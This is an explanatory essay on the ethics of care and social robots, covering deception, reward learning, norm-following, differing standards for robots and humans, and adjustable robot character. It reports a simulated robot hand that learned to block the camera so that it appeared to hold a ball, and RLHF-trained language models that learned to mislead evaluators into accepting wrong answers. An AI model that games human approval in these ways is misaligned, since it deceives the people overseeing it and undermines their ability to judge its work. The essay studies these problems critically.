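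The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, Coeckelbergh argues that robots can't intend to deceive, since intention requires consciousness, and that people may one day stop demanding authentic emotions and settle for appropriate ones. But he agrees that using a robot to reduce an old person's human contact is morally wrong. He also advises today's designers to avoid robots that strike people as deceptive, at least if they want people to trust the robots.

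Reminding people that they are dealing with a machine may not help much. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* describes "partial deception", in which people know this and still hesitate to hurt a robot or begin to care for it. Sharkey and Sharkey likewise doubt that a robot could stop people from becoming attached to it by repeating that it had no emotions. They would put the burden of proof on manufacturers, as with new medicines, and prohibit robots for babies, young children and vulnerable old people until the maker produced convincing evidence of benefit. This standard is demanding, but an advantage is that nobody would need to prove what the designers had intended or what the robot feels.

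### The hand that seemed to hold a ball

Deception without intention can also arise while a robot is learning. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about joint work with DeepMind, contains a well-known example. The researchers wanted to train simulated robots without writing a formula for success. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one in which the robot did better. The software built a model that predicted these choices, and the robot learned by trial and error to do whatever the model scored highly. The person then compared more clips.

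The method worked well for several tasks, including a backflip. But when the task was to grasp a ball, the simulated hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera. On the screen it appeared to be holding the ball, and the viewers approved. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

Nobody had programmed the hand to deceive anyone, and it had no information about the viewers. It received the same reward for a real grasp as for one that looked real, and the second was easier to learn. To use invented numbers, suppose that early in training an attempt at a real grasp gets approval 10% of the time, while blocking the view gets it 90% of the time. If a viewer with a second camera catches 80% of the fakes, faking still gets approval 18% of the time. She would have to catch about 89% before a real attempt did better.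 The hand could close the gap by getting better at grasping, but it won't practise grasping while faking gets approval more often.

The example is a single anecdote from a simulation, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It does show why appearance is weaker evidence once someone trains a machine to produce it. Danaher would advise the viewer to gather more evidence, which works here because a view from the side shows that the hand isn't holding the ball. But if training includes the side view, the hand will learn to look right from there too. It may do so by actually holding the ball, or by finding an angle that the training still doesn't cover.

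The same problem has since turned up in language models, which companies commonly train on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about a long text, or the computer programs it wrote, were correct. Training on human approval made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The evaluators might have caught more mistakes with longer to check, but a visitor who glances down a corridor has even less time than they did.

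A care robot trained on visitors' ratings would be under the same pressure. So a home that used such ratings would need to compare them with something visitors can't see, such as how many residents fall.

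## Making robots follow the norms people already hold

A care robot trained on visitors' ratings learns to please whoever is watching. Many roboticists and ethicists would rather it learned and followed the social norms of its workplace. In a nursing home, these might include knocking before entering a room, speaking more quietly after supper and letting an old woman go through a door first. Observers judge largely by such norms, so a robot that followed them should rarely look wrong.

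People use norms to predict each other, so a robot that shares those norms is easier to walk past, work beside and leave alone with a relative. Most norms are unwritten and vary from one home to the next, so a designer in another country could never list them all, but a robot in the home might learn them.

Norms can also hold knowledge that the people who follow them have lost. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, mention a custom among some Latin American groups of adding a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. Most of the cooks can explain it only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, and a lack of niacin causes pellagra, which can kill. A kitchen robot that skipped every step it saw no reason for would leave out the ash and put the family at risk of pellagra.

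### Rules that benefit nobody

Other norms have no hidden benefit, so it is less obvious why a robot should follow them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these silly rules. Obeying an important rule, such as a speed limit, directly benefits other people, while obeying a silly rule, such as a dress code, leaves them no better or worse off. People may still care intensely about a silly rule, so the name is not meant as an insult.

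Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A robot that learned to make arrows by working out what helps an arrow fly would drop most of these practices. Its arrows would fly well but offend the Awá. The villagers laugh at the one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows far too long, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

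Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model to explain why groups have such rules. Group members repeatedly meet in pairs. At each meeting, an outsider has a chance to break a rule, with one member as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. Some members always punish violations they witness, and others never do. Punishers give up a small part of their payoff to identify themselves, so the outsider obeys only in front of a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's payoff is zero either way. Any member can leave the group permanently and receive nothing more. Ignoring what punishers give up to identify themselves, members gain by staying only if more than half the group are punishers, and nobody knows the true share.

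Each meeting gives a member some evidence of how likely bystanders are to punish. If she has counted *a* punishers and *b* non-punishers, including a starting guess, she estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as *a*/(*a* + *b*). In one simulation, a shock had left members with a weak starting guess of 1.2 to 0.8, or 60%, which happened to be right. One encounter with a non-punisher lowers her estimate to 1.2/3, or 40%, and she may leave a group worth staying in. Silly rules add meetings without replacing any important ones. If nine rules in ten are silly, she has about ten meetings in the time she would otherwise have one, and nine of them can't hurt her. Meeting six punishers and four non-punishers would bring her estimate to 7.2/12, back to 60%.

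The simulations used 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. About three-quarters of the groups with 90% silly rules survived for 250 time steps after the shock, with around 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which is also a success because their members were better off leaving. Silly rules help only if the fee is low, however. When the fee was high and members already had a good idea of the share of punishers, the rules were a waste, and the groups with the most silly rules collapsed soonest.

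The model doesn't quite support the idea that a robot should obey silly rules to show observers that it respects the important ones. In the model, members learn from a silly rule whether other members will enforce the rules, and the outsider who obeys it has no principles. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open what would happen if a road filled up with self-driving cars that ignored silly rules, which might deprive human drivers of the same information.

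In people, small courtesies are probably some evidence of good conduct. A new nurse who has learned to knock has probably learned about confidentiality too. But one team may have programmed a robot to knock while another programmed how it handles data, so a companion robot could follow every courtesy in the building while sending recordings to an advertiser. Anyone who trusted the robot because of its manners would be applying a sensible rule about people to a machine that is built differently.

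The distinction is still useful to a designer. If a robot gave every rule the same weight, it would compromise on all of them equally whenever it couldn't follow them all. But a care robot that hears a resident fall should enter without knocking.

### Learning from a pointless taboo

Members of these groups knew the rules from the start and could recognise a violation. Köster and colleagues did not assume that their software agents could recognise one. The agents had to learn everything, including how to move, by trial and error from coloured pixels. They collected berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, after which every berry was worth 1 point. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

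In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others. Punishing an agent marked this way earned a net 15 points. In other populations, a second, harmless berry was also taboo. A third set of populations had no taboos, and their agents never learned to avoid the poison.

Agents that had the harmless taboo as well as the useful one ate less poison throughout training than agents with only the useful one. They got more practice at punishing early on, so breaking a taboo reliably led to punishment and they learned to stop. Some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing agents that had done nothing wrong, which didn't happen in populations with both. However, the extra taboo raised total points only in the middle of training.

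The game also made enforcement unusually attractive, because an agent that punished correctly earned a net reward, whereas a person who tells a stranger to lower his voice usually just annoys him. The result supports the idea that pointless rules can help a group learn to police itself, but it provides little evidence about whether a newcomer could work out the group's rules.

### Telling a rule from a habit

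A norm-following robot would need to work out a group's hidden rules, and Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this skill in *Reading the Room*. A newcomer, run by a small model, joined two other AI agents in debating difficult exam questions. The other two shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden rule, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the rule, they replied "No response." The 48 rules were arbitrary so that no model could know them from its training data.

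A newcomer that only remembered the last ten debates hardly ever followed the rule, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, filled the role. Performance improved much more when Wynn and colleagues added a separate component that analysed the others' messages and edited the newcomer's to match, though results varied with the kind of rule and the model.

Then the researchers gave the established agents some personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also copied the most habits. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's written summary also listed another symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as required. Next, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying left less room for the answer. Preschool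 children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models mostly carried on. For Gemma 4 31B, the best of them at following rules, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

A care robot with this weakness might see that all the nurses knock, that one hums and that another props the fire door open with a chair, and copy all three habits. Humming would be harmless, but propping open a fire door could be dangerous. In one respect the test was harder than real life, because the newcomer could only watch and take part, while a robot in a nursing home could ask a nurse whether propping the door open is a rule. A robot on a pavement would mostly get no answer, because strangers tend to be less forthcoming.

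### Whom to help first

A robot might also rely on what its language model has already learned about a country. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether this works. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must choose whom to help first: many people or few, a younger or an older person, a person of higher or lower status. They gave the scenarios to four models in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, and collected 57,600 decisions.

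Ng and Kasneci compared the models' choices with those in the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. In all four countries people leaned towards sparing the many, the young and those of higher status, but to different degrees. The preference for the larger group, for instance, was much stronger in the United States than in Japan, where it was the weakest of 117 countries. Ng and Kasneci measured whether the models' choices put the countries in the same order as people's choices did, on a scale from −1 for the reverse order, through 0 for no relation, to +1 for a perfect match. The overall score was 0.086, and only Mistral Large, at 0.315, did noticeably better.

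The models matched the order and direction of people's preferences in about 31% of cases for English and Spanish, but only 19% for Chinese and 17% for Japanese. When numbers were at stake, their answers often did not depend on the country, and GPT-4o gave identical answers for all four countries in 83% of these cases. Giving a model information about local tendencies, with examples, helped most, while asking it to reason step by step sometimes made the results worse. All four models were old when the audit appeared, so a newer one may well match Japanese preferences better.

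The value of a good score is less clear, because the benchmark comes from fatal car crashes and people may have quite different views about who should get a tutor or a train ticket. Matching people's preferences may also be the wrong aim. In one dilemma about status and care, a robot must give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. GPT-4o always chose the person of lower status in 9 of the 16 versions of these dilemmas, which goes against the recorded leaning in all four countries but seems decent. It did not favour people of lower status consistently, since it usually put a celebrity ahead of an ordinary traveller for a rebooked ticket. Ng and Kasneci stress that they measured sensitivity to culture, not moral correctness, and a hospital choosing a robot would have to consider both.

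### Seven troubles

Two philosophers of technology have collected seven such problems from sociology and political theory. They criticize the literature on norm-following robots for tending to assume norms are good, when a norm is only what people expect of each other.

| Trouble | What goes wrong | With a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bias | Designers take one group's norms for everyone's | A receptionist robot asks all visitors to uncover their faces, including Muslim women who wear a veil |
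| Paternalism | A few people choose norms for others' own good | A robot refuses commands that contain swear words |
| Tyranny of the majority | The larger group's norms win, however bad they are | Bigoted users vote for a robot that shares their prejudices |
| Pluralistic ignorance | People keep a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each thinks the others like it | A robot learns the norm by watching and makes it look even more popular |
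| Paths of least resistance | People keep a norm from habit after rejecting it | Staff who believe in equality recommend a male voice for the robot that gives orders |
| Outdated norms | People drop a norm and the robot doesn't | A robot goes on offering handshakes in a pandemic |
| Robot-induced norm change | Using the robot creates norms that nobody wanted | A nurse-like robot gets people used to care from machines |

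Norm bias, pluralistic ignorance and outdated norms limit the proposal but don't refute it. In each case the robot is mistaken about what the people around it want, and better information would help. Designers can consult the people they tend to forget. They can also ask about norms in private. Researchers who did this found that many American students disliked heavy drinking and wrongly thought they were unusual, which a robot that only watched their parties would have missed.

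Keeping up with change is more awkward, because the first people to abandon a norm look exactly like people breaking it. A slow robot may also hold its users back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this for personal AI assistants, though not for robots. In their model, the norms of a society drift at a steady speed. A user learns from the people and events around her at rate *w*. Her assistant updates its picture of her values at rate *u*, and meanwhile pulls her back towards that picture with strength *p*. In the long run her values trail behind the changing norms by

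lag = speed of change × (*p* + *u*) / (*u* × *w*)

With the paper's standard settings (*p* and *u* both 0.1, *w* 0.05), she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would fall to 24 steps, so faster updates remove most but not all of the lag the assistant adds. In simulations of a sudden, extreme change, people whose assistant had a strong pull kept using it while both were badly out of date, because they still agreed with it.

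The pull is an assumption of the model, not a finding. The model also treats the drifting norms as the best ones to have, but some changes are for the worse. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting such changes may be a moral duty.

Whether a robot is paternalistic depends on whether it enforces a norm or only follows it. A robot that never swears imposes nothing on anyone, but one that ignores people who swear is policing them. The obvious remedy is for robots to follow norms without enforcing them. This gives up part of the benefit of silly rules, since the groups in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model depend on bystanders to enforce them. Giving that up seems worthwhile, because few nursing home residents would want a robot to correct their table manners.

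The changes robots cause in people's behaviour are hardly an argument against norm-following in particular. Voice assistants follow few norms, and some people who use them a lot have started to sound curt with other humans. The worry about nurse-like robots is about whether a machine should have the job, and it would remain even if the robot's manners were perfect.

Paths of least resistance are a more serious problem, because asking people doesn't reliably help. The staff who recommend a male voice are sincere. Still, somebody could notice that the recommendation conflicts with the company's stated commitment to equality, so this too is a limit.

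The tyranny of the majority defeats the claim that obeying local norms is enough to make a robot's conduct right. Where the norms are unjust, learning them better makes the robot's conduct worse. A robot that had mastered the norms of a segregated American town would have turned black customers away from a lunch counter, and most of the white people watching would have seen nothing wrong. The objection doesn't defeat a more modest proposal, in which the robot first rules out whatever its moral principles forbid and then uses local norms to choose among the remaining actions. For example, it would check its principles to see whether it may enter a resident's room, then follow the local norm of knocking first. Someone still has to choose the principles, and majority support doesn't show that they are right.

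### One standard or two

Suppose a nursing home has settled its norms, and its nurses sometimes stand in a resident's way for a minute to prevent a fall. A robot that watched them would learn to do the same. But a visitor may accept this from a nurse and not from a robot, in which case the robot has learned a norm that doesn't apply to it. Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff (2025) call such a difference in standards a value fork. If people hold humans and machines to different standards, the instruction "do what people think right" doesn't specify which standard the robot should follow, so the designer has to choose one.

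Sometimes the designer doesn't have to choose between the two standards. If people think a nurse is allowed to block the resident but a robot isn't, a robot that doesn't block her meets both standards, although she may slip. The designer does have to choose when one standard requires what the other forbids. Chen and Xie cite Kneer and Viehoff's finding that people want fairness more often from an AI than from a human. That preference could create such a conflict when a robot divides a nurse's time between residents.

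In a paper of April 2026, Chen and Xie question the basis of the fork. They suspected that it might shrink or vanish once people remembered that humans design machines. But their mine experiment found no clear fork to begin with, and mentioning the robot's engineers opened a gap between the robot and the repairman. This result counts less against Kneer and Viehoff's view than it might seem to, because they had said that a fork was unlikely in dilemmas like this one, where most people already favour saving the greater number.

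Chen and Xie conclude that a designer can choose from three standards: those people apply to a human in the situation, to a machine, and to whoever programs the machine. A robot that met the standard for machines could still upset people when they learned that somebody had programmed it to act that way. Teaching the public about AI might not help, since participants' knowledge of it made no detectable difference to their answers.

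The third standard raises a problem for robots that learn norms by watching. The story described the robot only as "programmed" by engineers, and Chen and Xie don't know whether people would be as strict if it had learned its behaviour from data. If people would be more lenient, a company would have a reason to present its own choices as behaviour the robot had learned from the nurses.

In the corridor case, the designer should probably choose the robot's standard based on why the visitor wants a separate one for robots. If she only doubts the robot's competence, the nurses' standard is enough once the robot has a good record. If she objects to any machine overruling a person, the designer should treat that as a view about her aunt's rights and give the robot the stricter standard, at least until the aunt herself says otherwise.

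### Adjusting a robot's character

A manufacturer that sells to hundreds of nursing homes can't write a new rulebook for each. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, suggest giving every robot the same rules and an adjustable character that determines when it may make exceptions. They tested the idea in a simulation where a robot reminds a resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but doesn't take the medicine. The robot can report the missed dose to a care worker, only record it, or remind the resident again. Its rules require it to obey the resident and to report anyone who acknowledges a reminder and then skips the dose.

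The character consists of three settings: how much the robot values the resident's autonomy, how much it values their wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. The robot also has a library of cases with an expert's opinion on each. It breaks a rule only if the most similar cases favour doing so and the action suits its character. The higher the setting for autonomy or wellbeing, the smaller the gain in that value needed for the robot to break a rule.

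Ramanayake and Nallur tried four characters in six situations, with more or less vital medicines and with or without two earlier missed doses. When a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, all four robots alerted the care worker at the first broken promise, because the expert agreed with the rule. They differed most over something like a painkiller, with no earlier doses missed. Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable):

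| Character | What the robot did about the painkiller | First ethicist | Second ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, very cautious | Kept on reminding the resident | 3 | 3 |
| Favours autonomy, takes risks | Reminded the resident several times, then just recorded it | 4 | 5 |
| Moderate on all three | The same | 4 | 4 |
| Favours wellbeing, takes risks | Told the care worker after the second broken promise | 4 | 3 |

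The cautious robot shows how a character can go wrong. It nagged the resident because it would not risk leaving them alone and would not override them.

Some of the numbers behind these choices are questionable. On the scale for autonomy, reporting a missed dose to a nurse scores −0.7 and physically restraining the resident scores −1, but most people would place the two much further apart. One practitioner supplied all the expert opinions, which could introduce the norm bias that a library of local cases is supposed to correct. Ramanayake and Nallur say that they simplified the simulation and don't intend it for real use.

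The ethicists gave the same rating in 12 of the 24 cases and differed by one point in another ten. In the other two, the resident had missed two doses of a medicine of medium importance, such as one for blood pressure, and both robots that favour autonomy reported the resident straight away. The first ethicist gave them 5. The second gave them 3 and thought that robots like these should have respected the resident's choice, even against the expert's opinion.

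The disagreement is real, though the instructions probably encouraged it, since the ethicists had to consider the robot's character, its rules and the expert's opinion without being told which mattered most. On the second ethicist's view, a robot can do what the expert recommends and still deserve a lower mark for acting out of character. It would be odd for a doctor worried about a stroke to complain about this, but reasonable for a resident who had chosen this robot because the home told her it would respect her decisions. The home could prevent her complaint by telling her beforehand which missed doses the robot will report regardless of its settings.
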